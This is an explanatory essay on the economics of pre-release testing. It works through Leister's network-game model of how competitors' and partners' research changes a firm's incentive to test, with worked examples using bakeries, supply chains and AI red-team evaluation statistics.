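# Competing developers' incentives to test before release, and the certification of testing effort

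## What does a developer learn from testing, and what decides how much it tests?

Before a firm releases a new product, it has to decide whether to offer it to a few trial customers, say, or to anyone who will pay, while knowing only part of what the product is worth and what damage it can do. To learn more, a drug company runs clinical trials, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) has people and programs try to provoke its model into harmful answers. Testing costs money and delays the release, so each firm has to decide when to stop. Economists study this choice as information acquisition. Much of their theory deals with cases where competitors and partners are testing too, because what they learn and do changes what a firm's own knowledge is worth.

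Leister (2015), in *Information Acquisition and Response in Peer-effects Networks*, models this situation as a network whose members each pay for information and then act on it. The simplest case is a firm that no other firm affects. It is a good starting point because the effects of other firms can be seen by comparison with it.

### The vocabulary

A baker with an idea for a new loaf does not know how well it will sell, so he hands out slices one Saturday. The tasters' verdict is a *signal*, an imperfect indication of an unknown fact (here, the demand for the loaf). *Signal quality*, written e, is the correlation between the signal and the fact. If the tasters praise everything, e is near 0 and the baker learns almost nothing. If their verdict always matches later sales, e is 1. *Testing effort*, or the scale of testing, is the amount of resources a developer uses to find out, such as flour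 and time for the baker, or test runs, hours, staff or computing power for a technology company.

A café next door to the bakery is considering a lunch menu built around the loaf. The more loaves the baker makes, the more the café gains from the menu, and a busier menu gives the baker more reason to bake. Decisions that reinforce each other are *strategic complements*. A second bakery across the street uses a similar recipe, and every loaf that one bakery sells lowers what the other can earn from baking one more. Decisions that discourage each other are *strategic substitutes*. A *link* is the effect of one firm's action on another's gain from acting, so the link between baker and café is positive and the link between the two bakeries is negative. In Leister's example, two oil companies and an industry lobbyist each decide whether to back a new deep-sea drill. The companies compete, so the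 links between them are negative. Each has positive links with the lobbyist, whose campaign for subsidies is worthwhile only if the companies use the drill.

The two links between a pair of firms can also differ. Two bakeries of the same size hurt each other equally, so their links are *symmetric*, meaning they have the same size and sign. A market stall that copies a famous handbag gains when the brand expands, but the brand loses when the stall expands. If these two effects are equally large, the links are *antisymmetric*.

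There are two easily confused standards for judging how much the firms learn. The *joint optimum* is the set of signal qualities that maximises the sum of the firms' own payoffs, as a single owner of both bakeries and the café would choose. The *social optimum* also counts the effects on customers and outsiders, such as the family that gets cheaper bread when two bakeries compete, or the neighbour with a nut allergy. Leister measures his firms against the joint optimum, and he notes that network games leave out the consumer side of the market. This omission may not matter much for bread. But when a product can injure people who never bought it, firms could test too much by the standard of the joint optimum and still test far too little for everyone else.

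### How scale becomes quality

Suppose that the unknown fact has variance 1, and that each test yields the fact plus an independent error with variance v. Averaging n tests shrinks the variance of the error to v/n. The correlation between the average and the fact then satisfies

e² = n / (n + v),

a formula that Leister derives in an appendix for normally distributed errors. With v = 4, one test gives e of about 0.45, four tests give 0.71 and sixteen give 0.89. Each step quadruples the effort, and the second step buys less than the first.

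The signal's quality, e, is a correlation, which is easier to picture in a version of the model where the fact is either good or bad, with even odds. The signal is then right with probability (1 + e)/2, so qualities of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89 correspond to being right about 72%, 85% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

The value of e depends on v as much as on the number of tests. One sharper test (v = 1) brings e to 0.71, while the blunter kind takes four tests to get there. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates how wide the gap can be. Kaur, who works at a security vendor's laboratory, compares two ways of red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults. The first is a campaign by a skilled attacker that would draw harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable model 10% of the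 time. The second is a fixed list of prompts on which a dangerous model fails once in a thousand tries and an acceptable one half as often. A single campaign that finds nothing provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from the list. These rates are illustrative rather than measured, but the number of tests alone still doesn't show how much evidence they provide. Kaur adds that a hundred probes by an expert count as only one trial if the expert chooses each in light of the last.

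The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If all the baker's tasters are his cousins, adding more cousins will average out their individual moods but not their shared loyalty. A shared error with variance 1 would keep e at or below 0.71, no matter how many cousins he added.

### Rare failures

When a developer tests for dangers, the unknown is often a failure rate, and failures may be so rare that testing never produces one. If a product fails with probability p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests is about 3/n. A developer therefore needs about 300 clean tests to support the claim that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Kaur's more exact counts are 299 and about 2,995. A claim of less than one failure in 100,000 needs close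 to 300,000 clean tests.

The rule comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. Specialists in drug safety use it for side effects that no trial participant suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also works for subgroups. Because a subgroup has fewer patients than the whole trial, the developer can only make a weaker claim about it. If no one suffers a given side effect in a trial of 3,000 patients, 300 of them elderly, the trial can support a rate below 0.1% for patients in general but only below 1% for the elderly.

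Testing at scale therefore teaches a developer much more about some facts than about others. With v = 4, 300 tests raise e above 0.99 for something like average performance, but the same 300 tests have about a 97% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

The bound is a ceiling on the failure rate, not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire once it enters a further calculation. A firm that has 300 clean tests and good engineering reasons to expect a rate near one in a million should not plan as if one use in a hundred will fail. They argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and advise putting all the available information into the estimate.

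The opposite mistake is to treat tests as independent and representative when they are neither. Developers of AI test sets often write prompts in groups of near-paraphrases, and a model that handles one prompt in a group will tend to handle the others. Kaur works through a case with 25 prompts to a group and a correlation of 0.1 within groups. There, 3,000 prompts passed without a failure count as roughly 29% of that number, or fewer than 900, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Trying each prompt only once can also miss failures, because language models answer partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that ran each prompt 100 times under fixed settings and found some failures in every model, which a single run would often have missed. If the tests differ from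 what customers will do with the product, a clean record puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use without a further assumption connecting the two, which more tests of the same kind cannot supply.

### A firm on its own

How much testing is worth paying for depends on what the firm would do with the result. Let x be how widely the firm releases its product. The firm already knows the average value of wider release, a, and does not know the remainder, ω, which averages zero and has variance 1. A dangerous product, in so far as the danger costs the firm itself something, has a low ω. The payoff is

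(a + ω)x − x²/2,

where the last term stands for diminishing returns. If the firm knew ω it would choose x = a + ω.

The firm sees only a signal, θ, which averages zero and also has variance 1. Its best guess of ω is eθ, the signal discounted for its unreliability, so it chooses x = a + eθ. With a = 2 and e = 0.707, it releases at 2.71 if the signal is one standard deviation above average and at 1.29 if it is one below. A firm's *responsiveness*, β, is how strongly its action follows its signal. For a firm on its own, β equals e, and the two can differ only when there are other firms.

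Substituting this choice into the payoff and averaging over all signals gives (a² + e²)/2. Without testing, the firm would have earned a²/2, so the gain from testing is e²/2, whatever the value of a. All of this gain comes from changing the decision, so a firm that would release at x = a regardless of the result gains nothing from knowing it.

A firm weighs the gain from testing, e²/2, against the cost of reaching quality e. More testing is worthwhile as long as it adds more to the gain than to the cost. The gain grows at the rate e, so the firm stops where marginal cost equals e. Leister's results hold for a broad family of cost functions. The numerical examples here and later use a convenient one, e⁴/2. Its marginal cost is 2e³, and setting e = 2e³ gives e² = 1/2, or e of about 0.707. This is the *isolated level*, the signal quality a firm would choose if no other firm affected it. With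 v = 4, reaching it takes exactly four tests.

| Tests (v = 4) | Signal quality e | Gain e²/2 | Cost e⁴/2 | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

In this example, the firm loses as much by stopping at one test as by going on to sixteen, but only because of the numbers chosen. The cost function was also chosen for convenience. It implies that from the fourth test on, each test costs less than the one before, which need not be true of real testing programmes. The isolated level does not depend on this assumption, since a firm that paid a flat 1/32 per test would also stop at four. Leister has a reservation about flat prices, which leave no room for early gains while a firm is still finding out where to look. The more serious limitation is that e²/2 is the firm's private gain. ω excludes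 harm to strangers that never comes back to the firm as a lawsuit or a lost sale, so 0.707 does not account for it.

### Why the value rises faster than the quality

Doubling e quadruples e²/2. Leister attributes this to two effects that multiply each other. A better signal makes the firm's response more likely to go in the right direction, and because the firm can trust the signal more, it also benefits from responding more strongly.

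If a firm follows a signal of quality e with strength β, it gains βe − β²/2. At e = 0.4, the best strength is 0.4 and the gain is 0.08. If e rises to 0.8 but the firm still responds with strength 0.4, the gain is 0.24. If it also raises its strength to 0.8, the gain is 0.32. The gain rises linearly with quality when the response is fixed, but faster than linearly when the firm can respond more strongly to a better signal.

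On this account, the first bit of signal quality is worth almost nothing, since a firm hardly acts on a nearly useless signal. Radner and Stiglitz argued in 1984 that something like this holds quite generally. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, explain that if the first small amount of information has zero marginal value and the information is not useless, its returns must increase over some range. They also mention exceptions. In a later article, *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, they point out that the original proof allowed only finitely many states and signals, which rules out most models of how much information to buy, and they give conditions under which the result still holds.

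This is consistent with the ordinary experience that the first few tests teach the most, because it measures testing by e rather than by the number of tests. Returns per test in the example diminish from the start. The first test adds 0.10 to the gain, the next three add 0.05 each on average, and the twelve after that add about 0.0125 each. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, makes the general point that whether the value of information has diminishing returns depends on how one measures the amount of information. A finance director deciding on one more week of testing should think in tests. For the theory of several firms, e is the better unit because it determines how much one firm can infer from its own signal about what another has seen.

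The firm chooses an intermediate level of testing, such as 0.707, only because cost eventually grows faster than gain. If the cost were c·e²/2 instead of e⁴/2, both gain and cost would grow with the square of e, and the firm would test to the limit if c were below 1 and not at all if c were above 1. When cost and gain grow at nearly the same rate, a small change in the value of knowledge can greatly change how much a firm tests.

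Other firms are an obvious source of such changes. This raises the questions of how their research and decisions lead a firm to test more or less than it would in isolation, and whether it helps to let them see how much the firm has tested. *Certification of effort* means credibly publishing how much a firm has tested, without necessarily publishing what it found. Leister (2020), in *Information acquisition and welfare in network games*, proposes such a policy, publicising players' investments in information, to remedy choices that fall short of the joint optimum.

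## How does a competitor's research change the value of one's own?

A firm on its own uses a signal only to judge the unknown fact. When other firms are studying the same fact, it can also use the signal to guess what they have seen and what they will do. If the baker's Saturday tasters love the new loaf, the bakery across the street has probably heard much the same from its own tasters and will bake more too, so the good news is worth less to the baker than if nobody else had it. But if customers at the café next door have also been asking for the loaf, the café will build its lunch menu around it, and the news is worth more because the baker gains more from baking.

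The oil companies and the lobbyist in Leister's example make the same inferences. On learning that the drill works, a company can expect more competition in using it, while the lobbyist can expect the companies to make her campaign worthwhile.

A competitor changes the value of a firm's research only if the competitor has learned something too. If the second bakery tests nothing, it will bake the same number of loaves whatever the tasters think, so the baker can't learn anything about its output from his own signal. Its presence lowers his profits but doesn't change what his research is worth.

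### Two firms

Take the firm from the previous section and add a second one. If the first firm releases its product to the extent x and the other to the extent y, the first firm's payoff is

(a + ω + s·y)x − x²/2,

where s is the link. The other firm's payoff has the same form. Both firms study the same unknown ω, and their errors are independent.

The first firm sees a signal θ₁ of quality e₁. As before, its best guess of ω is e₁θ₁. Its best guess of the other firm's signal, which has quality e₂, is e₁e₂θ₁. Both qualities appear in the product because only ω connects the two signals. If both qualities are 0.707, a firm whose signal is one standard deviation above average should expect the other firm's signal to be half a standard deviation above average.

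The other firm changes its release by β₂ for each unit of its own signal, so the first firm expects a change of e₁e₂β₂θ₁. Its own responsiveness is therefore

β₁ = e₁ + e₁e₂sβ₂.

The term e₁ is the response of a firm with no competitor, and the rest is a correction for what the other firm will do. Suppose s is −0.1, both firms have a quality of 0.676, and one of them gets a signal one standard deviation above average. Its estimate of ω alone would lead it to expand by 0.676. But it expects its competitor to expand by about 0.30, which reduces the gain from expanding by 0.03, so it expands by 0.647.

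To see how much the first firm tests, write the equation as β₁ = Ae₁, with A = 1 + se₂β₂. Leister's firms choose their signal qualities in secret, so the other firm cannot react to e₁ and the first firm can treat A as a fixed number. Its gain from the signal is again half the square of its responsiveness, or A²e₁²/2. This grows at the rate A²e₁, which equals β₁²/e₁. The firm therefore tests until

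β₁²/e₁ = marginal cost.

For an isolated firm, A is 1 and the rule from the previous section applies. Otherwise, the other firm's research multiplies the value of the first firm's research by A².

With the cost function e⁴/2, the rule becomes e₁ = 0.707A. If s is +0.1 and the other firm starts at the isolated level, with e₂ and β₂ both 0.707, then A is 1.05 and the first firm raises its quality to 0.742. Expecting this, the other firm raises its quality to 0.748, and after a few more rounds both settle at 0.749. If s is −0.1, the first firm cuts its quality to 0.672. The other firm then faces slightly less of a threat from a less informed opponent, so it cuts its quality only to 0.677, and the two settle at 0.676.

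| Link s | Quality e | Responsiveness β | Value of research, as a multiple of an isolated firm's (A²) | Tests (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.676 | 0.647 | 0.91 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 4 |
| +0.1 | 0.749 | 0.794 | 1.12 | 5.1 |

The small differences in quality correspond to larger differences in effort. A firm with a partner runs 28% more tests than an isolated firm, and a firm with a competitor runs 16% fewer.

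The example probably overstates the effect for most real pairs of firms, because it assumes that both firms are uncertain about exactly the same thing. In Leister's full model, each firm's unknown has a shared part and a part of its own. Both bakeries need to know whether the neighbourhood likes rye bread, but only one needs to know whether its old oven can bake it evenly. If the shared part accounts for half the variance, a link of 0.1 affects research as much as a link of 0.05 does in the example. If there is no shared part, both firms' research stays at the isolated level, however strongly they compete.

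### From two firms to a market

Economists have found the same pattern in larger markets. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. When demand is uncertain, a firm that discovers it is high wants to produce more. Other firms that discover this also want to produce more, and their extra output limits the rise in price. A firm's market research is therefore worth less when its competitors do more of it. Vives analysed such markets in 1988, and Leister credits him, among others, with showing that when firms' actions are substitutes, their information choices can be substitutes too, and likewise for complements.

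Hellwig and Veldkamp, in *Knowing What Others Know* (2009), derive the result for complements in games with many players. They summarize it as saying that players who want to do what others do also want to know what others know. For example, a shop that wants to keep its prices close to other shops' prices gains little from being the only one to notice that costs are about to rise, but it needs to know about the increase if the other shops have noticed it too.

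In the two-firm example, e₂β₂ rises when the other firm learns more. A then rises if the link s is positive and falls if it is negative.

This reasoning assumes that the firms do their research in secret. Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, point out that Vives made the same assumption. They consider it suitable where firms cannot verify the quality of each other's signals, have no way to communicate it, and act soon after doing the research. The assumption would suit a bakery deciding on Saturday evening what to bake on Sunday, but it might not suit a drug company that registers its clinical trials years before it sells anything.

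### Where the pattern breaks down

Secrecy matters most when firms care a great deal about matching each other. Suppose the right opening hour for the baker and for the café owner depends 90% on when the other opens and 10% on when customers arrive, which neither knows. Each loses the square of the gap between the chosen hour and the right one. Now suppose the baker improves his research, raising his e² from 0.5 to 0.6. If he does so in secret, the improvement is worth about 2.6 times as much when the café owner's e² is 0.5 as when it is 0.1, so the information choices are complements, as the general result suggests. But if she can see the improvement, it is worth only about a sixth as much when her e² is 0.5 as when it is 0.1, so the choices are substitutes.

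A café owner who knows that the baker is better informed expects him to react more to his news, so she reacts more to her own. Her opening hour then varies more, partly because of errors in her signal that the baker cannot see, which makes it harder for him to predict and match. The better informed she is, the more her behaviour changes. This problem disappears in a large crowd, where one shop's research has no noticeable effect on the average opening hour. The problem also depends on the payoffs. In the two-firm example, a firm loses nothing merely because the other's release varies, and positive links make research a complement whether or not the firms can see each other's testing.

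A different exception comes from projects that either succeed or fail. Szkup and Trevino, in *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change*, analyse a global game, in which players decide whether to join a common project after each receives a slightly different signal about how many participants it needs. In a new Sunday market, for example, a stallholder pays T to take part and receives 1 if the market succeeds. It succeeds if the share of stallholders who come is greater than 1 − θ, where θ is the quality of the location, which nobody knows. Joining is more attractive when others join, so the actions are complements.

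Better information helps a stallholder avoid two mistakes, joining a market that fails and staying away from one that succeeds. It is most useful to someone who worries about both. A stallholder who is almost sure that the market will fail has little use for a better forecast, because they will stay at home anyway. Other stallholders' information changes how good the location must be for the market to succeed. If most stallholders start out pessimistic, better information makes them rely less on that pessimism, so more of them join and the market can succeed in a worse location. Success then seems less remote to everyone, which gives each stallholder more reason to find out whether the market will succeed. In this case the stallholders' information choices are complements, as in the smoother games.

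But suppose that joining is expensive, with T above 1/2, and that the location's expected quality is a little above T. If the others already have precise signals, still better information can make them more selective, so that the market needs a better location to succeed. A poorly informed stallholder, who was already mainly afraid of paying for a failure, then becomes more inclined to stay at home, and a better forecast is worth less to him. With T = 0.7 and a combined precision of 4 for the prior and the least precise available signal, Szkup and Trevino's formula implies that this can happen when the expected quality is between 0.70 and about 0.96. There is a corresponding range when T is below 1/2 and none when it is exactly 1/2. Even within these ranges, the information choices are not always substitutes, because whether one stallholder's research encourages another's depends on how much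 each already knows.

The remaining exceptions arise because firms can often choose what to learn about as well as how much to learn. In the two-firm example, a bakery can make its signal less like its competitor's only by making it worse. A real bakery could ask commuters about the loaf while its competitor asks families. Hellwig and Veldkamp find that players whose actions are substitutes prefer information that differs from other players' information. The competitor's research may then change what the bakery's tests are about without changing how many it runs.

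Players who want to coordinate have the opposite preference. Denti (2016) lets players acquire information about what others know as well as about the unknown fact, and finds that players in coordination games have a strong incentive to learn what others know. This can make their actions fluctuate together for reasons unrelated to the fact, as when the baker and the café owner both prepare for a rush because each has heard that the other is preparing. The incentive weakens as the number of players grows and each becomes less important.

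In *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, Ui (2022) considers what happens when a public body, such as a central bank, publishes a more precise forecast and firms respond by doing less research of their own. If firms can choose only how precise their private signals are, the forecast can reduce their total profit only when their actions are strong substitutes, but if they can choose freely what to learn, it can do so only when their actions are strong complements. Ui attributes this reversal to firms cutting back their own research more sharply when their actions are complements. A forecast that everyone sees is especially useful to firms that want to act alike, so they give up more private information than the forecast provides.

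When players can choose among sources, stronger complementarity can lead to less research. *Information Acquisition and Use by Networked Players* (2019) analyses players who can draw on several sources and differ in how much they want to coordinate with their neighbours. Those whose payoffs depend most on others' actions, directly or through other players, acquire less information in total and rely more on relatively public signals. In the two-firm example, a stronger positive link always leads to more testing, but the firm there has only one source, which is no better for predicting its partner than for predicting ω.

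### When the same market can end up in different places

When research by one firm encourages research by another, a market can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no firm wants to change alone. Suppose that the baker and the café owner have a strong positive link, s = 0.5, and that each can either run a testing programme that gives e = 0.8 or do no tests. The programme is worth 0.32 to the baker if the café owner does no tests and 0.69 if she runs one too. If the programme costs 0.5, neither wants to be the only one to test, so both may do nothing. They may also both test, in which case each comes out 0.19 ahead. Which of these happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

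An all-or-nothing choice can have causes other than the nature of the tests. Amir and Lazzati study firms whose actions are complements and whose spending on research brings increasing returns in signal quality. They show that every intermediate amount of research is then worse for a firm than one of the extremes, so each firm buys either the best signal available or the worst. They call the condition restrictive. With the smooth cost function e⁴/2, two firms with equal links of any strength up to 1 have only one equilibrium, but both already choose perfect information at a positive link of 0.3. This is a good reason not to conclude much from this cost function when links are strong.

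Leister uses a different cost function, which rises without limit as e approaches 1, and gives each firm positive links of equal strength with four others. He reports that once the strength of each link exceeds 5/22, or about 0.23, the firms can settle at a low, medium or high level of quality. The medium level in such cases is usually a tipping point. If every firm expects the others to test slightly more than that, each wants to test more still, and they move towards the high level, while if they expect slightly less, they move towards the low one.

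How much a market's outcome can vary with firms' expectations also depends on what firms can find out about each other. Denti shows that when players in a small investment game can learn about one another's information, only the risk-dominant outcome remains, which is roughly the one each player would choose when very unsure what the other will do. Large investment games again have several equilibria, because a player gains little from studying any one of the many others.

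Strong substitutes can lead identical firms to make different choices. Suppose two identical bakeries have a link of −0.5 and the same all-or-nothing programme, which now costs 0.25. If neither tests, one of them can gain 0.32 by starting, which more than covers the cost. The other would then gain only about 0.15 from testing too, so it doesn't. If both were testing, each would gain 0.18, so one of them would stop. One bakery therefore ends up informed and the other uninformed. With a link of −0.1, both would run the programme.

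In Leister's version of this case, two competitors can choose any level of quality, and the negative link has to be much stronger before they choose different levels. He reports that they choose the same quality as long as the link is below 0.85 in size. Beyond that there is a second, unequal equilibrium, in which one firm buys a very precise signal and the other an imprecise one. The better informed firm prefers this outcome. The other firm would rather return to the equal one but cannot get there by testing more on its own, because as long as its competitor keeps reacting strongly to a very precise signal, additional tests cost it more than they bring in.

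These thresholds depend on Leister's choice of cost functions. More generally, he shows that when links are weak enough, there is only one equilibrium, in which every firm moves in the direction of its own signal.

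## How does a firm's position among competitors and partners decide how much it learns?

Most firms have several competitors and partners, which have competitors and partners of their own. The baker competes with the bakery across the street, supplies the café and buys flour from a mill that serves both bakeries. He can also be affected by firms he never deals with. If a second café opens near the other bakery, it changes how much that bakery wants to know about the loaf, which changes what the baker's own tests are worth to him.

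Leister's model covers such cases in two stages. Each firm first pays for a signal quality, which no other firm can see. Then each firm observes its own signal, and they all act at the same time. If firm i expands to the extent xᵢ, its payoff before the cost of testing is

(aᵢ + ω + Σ sᵢⱼxⱼ)xᵢ − xᵢ²/2,

where sᵢⱼ is the link from firm j to firm i, and the sum runs over all the other firms.

The model differs a little between versions. Leister used this payoff, with one unknown shared by all firms, in conference slides of December 2015. In the job-market paper of January 2015, each firm's unknown also has a part specific to that firm, which weakens the effect of the links on research. Leister's 2020 article in *Games and Economic Behavior* has the same core, a game in which firms use information on a network adjusted for how closely their signals correlate. The formulas for responsiveness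 and testing appear in both 2015 versions, and the formula for the effect of position comes from the job-market paper.

One slide shows a supply chain with an upstream firm, a downstream firm and a vertically integrated rival that does the work of both. These could be a mill, a baker who buys its rye flour, and a bread company that mills its own grain and runs its own shops. All three want to know the demand for rye bread. The mill and the baker each gain more from producing when the other produces more, so suppose the links between them are +0.1 each way. The bread company competes with both, with links of −0.1 each way.

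### From links to responses

Suppose the mill gets good news about rye. It can infer the bread company's signal only through ω, so, as in the two-firm example, the effect of the link between them is multiplied by both firms' signal qualities. A link of −0.1 between firms with qualities of 0.7 and 0.6 therefore affects the mill's response as if it were −0.042.

A firm's responsiveness adds up these scaled links:

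βᵢ = eᵢ + Σ sᵢⱼeᵢeⱼβⱼ.

With only one other firm, this is the equation from the previous section. Firm i still tests until βᵢ²/eᵢ equals its marginal cost.

With the cost function e⁴/2, a pocket calculator is enough to find the equilibrium. The testing rule becomes β² = 2e⁴, so β is 1.414e². Putting this into the equation for βᵢ and simplifying gives

eᵢ = 0.707 + Σ sᵢⱼeⱼ³.

Suppose all three firms start at the isolated level of 0.707. The bread company has two negative links, so it cuts its quality to 0.636. The mill and the baker each have positive and negative links that cancel, so at first neither has a reason to change. But they now face a less informed competitor, so they raise their quality to 0.717, which leads the bread company to cut its own a little more. The mill and the baker settle at 0.719 and the bread company at 0.633.

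| Firm | Sum of links | Quality e | Responsiveness β | Value of research, as a multiple of an isolated firm's | Tests (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill, baker (each) | 0 | 0.719 | 0.731 | 1.03 | 4.3 |
| Bread company | −0.2 | 0.633 | 0.566 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| Isolated firm | 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 4 |

The mill and the baker test more than an isolated firm does, even though their links add up to zero. The bread company's retreat triggers the whole increase.

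How much a firm learns depends on its costs as well as its position. In an extension of the job-market paper, Leister gives each firm its own cost function and finds that the testing rule still holds. If the bread company could reach every level of quality for about 20% less than the other two, all three would choose a quality of about 0.71.

Testing does not change a firm's average size. If a is 2 for everyone, the mill and the baker expand to 2.05 on average and the bread company to 1.59, whether or not anyone tests. These averages depend on the links before scaling, unlike the responses to news, which depend on the scaled links.

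### Adding up the paths

The equation for responsiveness is circular, because the mill's response depends on the baker's, which depends on the mill's. One way to solve it is to start with each firm's response to its own estimate of ω, then correct for its neighbours' responses, then for their neighbours' responses, and so on. Each correction corresponds to a path through the network, and its size is the product of the scaled links along the path and the signal quality of the firm at the end.

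The mill's responsiveness is 0.731, of which 0.719 comes from its own estimate of ω. The path to the baker adds 0.037, and the path to the bread company subtracts 0.029. Paths with two links together add 0.003, and all longer paths together add about 0.0002.

The signs along a path multiply. The path from the mill through the bread company to the baker has two negative links, so its contribution is positive. The bread company expects the baker to expand on good news and holds back somewhat, which helps the mill. The path from the mill through the baker to the bread company has only one negative link, so its contribution is negative. The baker expects competition from the bread company and buys less flour. A path can also lead back to where it began, as when the baker expands partly because he expects the mill to expand.

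Sociologists use sums like this to measure how central a person is in a group. The version Leister uses is named after Phillip Bonacich, who published it in 1987. It gives a high score to people with many contacts, especially contacts who score highly themselves. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou brought it into the theory of network games in 2006. Leister applies the measure to the scaled links and calls the result *informational centrality*. A firm's testing depends on its centrality, but the scaled links depend on every firm's testing, so the firms partly determine their own centrality.

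The sum is finite only if the links are weak enough. Two firms with perfect signals and a link of 0.5 would each respond twice as strongly as an isolated firm. As the link approaches 1, their responses grow without limit because each firm amplifies the other's response.

Centrality can rank firms differently from a count of their links. A firm with a single link of 0.19, to a partner that has enough other partners to reach a quality of 0.85, chooses a quality of 0.82. A firm with two links of 0.1, to partners that deal with nobody else, chooses only 0.79, although its links add up to slightly more.

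### A rule for weak links

When links are weak, long paths have little effect, and the sum of a firm's links is a good guide to how much it learns. Let e be the isolated level and S the sum of the links from other firms to this firm. All firms stay close to the isolated level, where responsiveness equals quality, so the multiplier A from the previous section is about 1 + e²S. The marginal gain from quality is A² times the firm's quality, so at the isolated level the links raise this gain from e to about e + 2e³S.

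The firm now gains more from extra quality than it pays for it, if S is positive, and so it tests more. Suppose it raises its quality by a small amount d. Its marginal gain rises by a further d, and its marginal cost rises by C″d, where C″ is the second derivative of the cost function at e. Gain and cost balance again when 2e³S + d = C″d, so

d = 2e³S / (C″ − 1).

The appendix to the job-market paper derives the same formula, but the body gives a different one. Under the formula in the body, firms with partners would test less than isolated firms, which contradicts Leister's own explanation of that formula.

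With the cost function e⁴/2, C″ is 3 and the firm's quality changes by 0.354 for each unit of S. For two firms with a link of +0.1, the rule predicts 0.742, and the exact answer is 0.749. For the supply chain, it predicts 0.636 for the bread company but no change for the mill and the baker, because it leaves out how firms react to one another's changes in testing.

How strongly a firm responds to its links depends on the shape of its cost function. If marginal cost rises only slightly faster than marginal gain, the denominator, C″ − 1, is close to zero, and even a weak link can change the firm's testing a great deal. If marginal cost rises much faster, the firm hardly reacts. One of Leister's cost functions, 0.03e²/(1 − e²), becomes very steep as e approaches 1. Its isolated level is 0.87, where C″ is about 13. With this function, a link sum of −0.2 lowers quality by about 0.02, compared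 with about 0.07 for the cost function e⁴/2.

Only the effects that other firms have on a firm enter S directly. If the stall that copies a handbag brand has an effect of −0.1 on the brand, and the brand has an effect of +0.1 on the stall, the brand chooses a quality of 0.667 and the stall 0.737, so the stall knows more about the demand for handbags than the brand does. A large mill that supplies a hundred small bakers, none of whom noticeably affects it, tests as if it were alone. Its testing may be extremely useful to the bakers, but that gives it no reason to test more.

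### When it pays to do the opposite

Strong competition can make a firm's information less valuable and can even reverse how the firm uses it. Leister's example is a wheel-shaped network, with one firm at the centre and three around the rim.

In a hypothetical market, a food truck parks among three stalls. The stalls attract customers to each other, with a link of 1/3 between each pair. The truck competes with all three, so its link with each stall is negative, and equally strong in both directions. All four want to know how large Saturday's crowd will be, and each has the steep cost function 0.03e²/(1 − e²).

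The stalls reinforce each other, so they learn a lot and respond strongly. When the truck's owner has no information, each stall chooses a quality of 0.95 and a responsiveness of 2.38. If the owner then raised his estimate of ω by one unit, he should expect each stall to expand by about 2.27 units, or 6.8 for the three together. If the link between the truck and each stall is −p, his gain from expanding would rise by only 1 − 6.8p. This is zero at p = 0.147, where the benefit of a bigger crowd is exactly offset by the harm from bigger stalls, so even a perfect forecast is useless to him.

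The forecast also has to be worth its cost. The gain from a signal of quality e is (1 − 6.8p)²e²/2, and the cost is always at least 0.03e². The owner therefore buys nothing when (1 − 6.8p)² is below 0.06, which happens when p is between 0.111 and 0.183. Leister reports the same limits. Solving his equations at several strengths of the link shows what happens on either side of this range.

| Link between truck and each stall | Truck's quality e | Truck's responsiveness β |
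|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| −0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.20 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| −0.25 | 0.90 | −1.15 |

Above 0.183, the owner pays for a forecast again, but now he stocks less when it predicts a big crowd and more when it predicts a small one. News of a big crowd is now bad for him because the stalls will respond to it so strongly. They respond even more strongly when he stocks this way, because they can expect less competition on busy days. Their responsiveness rises from 2.38 when he has no information to 3.16 when the link is −0.25.

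Leister describes the relation between centrality and testing as U-shaped. The quality of the signal a firm buys depends on the size of β, not its sign, so the least central firm can test as much as a firm with many partners. With a β of −0.25, the truck's owner buys a better signal than an isolated firm would. An observer could not tell from his spending on forecasts alone whether he would follow them or act against them.

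The width of the gap in the middle, where he buys nothing, depends on the cost function. If the cost were e⁴/2, the first bit of quality would cost so little that he would stop testing only at the single point where the two effects cancel. The reversal does not depend on the cost function, but it does require strong competition with well-informed neighbours. In the supply chain with links of 0.1, the bread company is far from the reversal, since the expected response of its competitors reduces the value of expanding on good news by only about a tenth. Leister's slides include a network of the same shape with links of 1/3 and −1/3, where the firm in the bread company's position buys no information.

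Many weak links can have the same effect as a few strong ones. In an example from the job-market paper, eight traders decide how much of an asset to hold. Some have plenty of money and dislike it when others buy, because this raises the price. Others are short of funds and may have to sell if the price falls, so they want others to buy. Every link has size 0.1. When five traders are short of funds, Leister's equations give the other three a signal quality of about 0.64. When six are short of funds, the other two buy no information. When seven are short of funds, the remaining trader buys a signal of quality 0.83 and trades against that signal.

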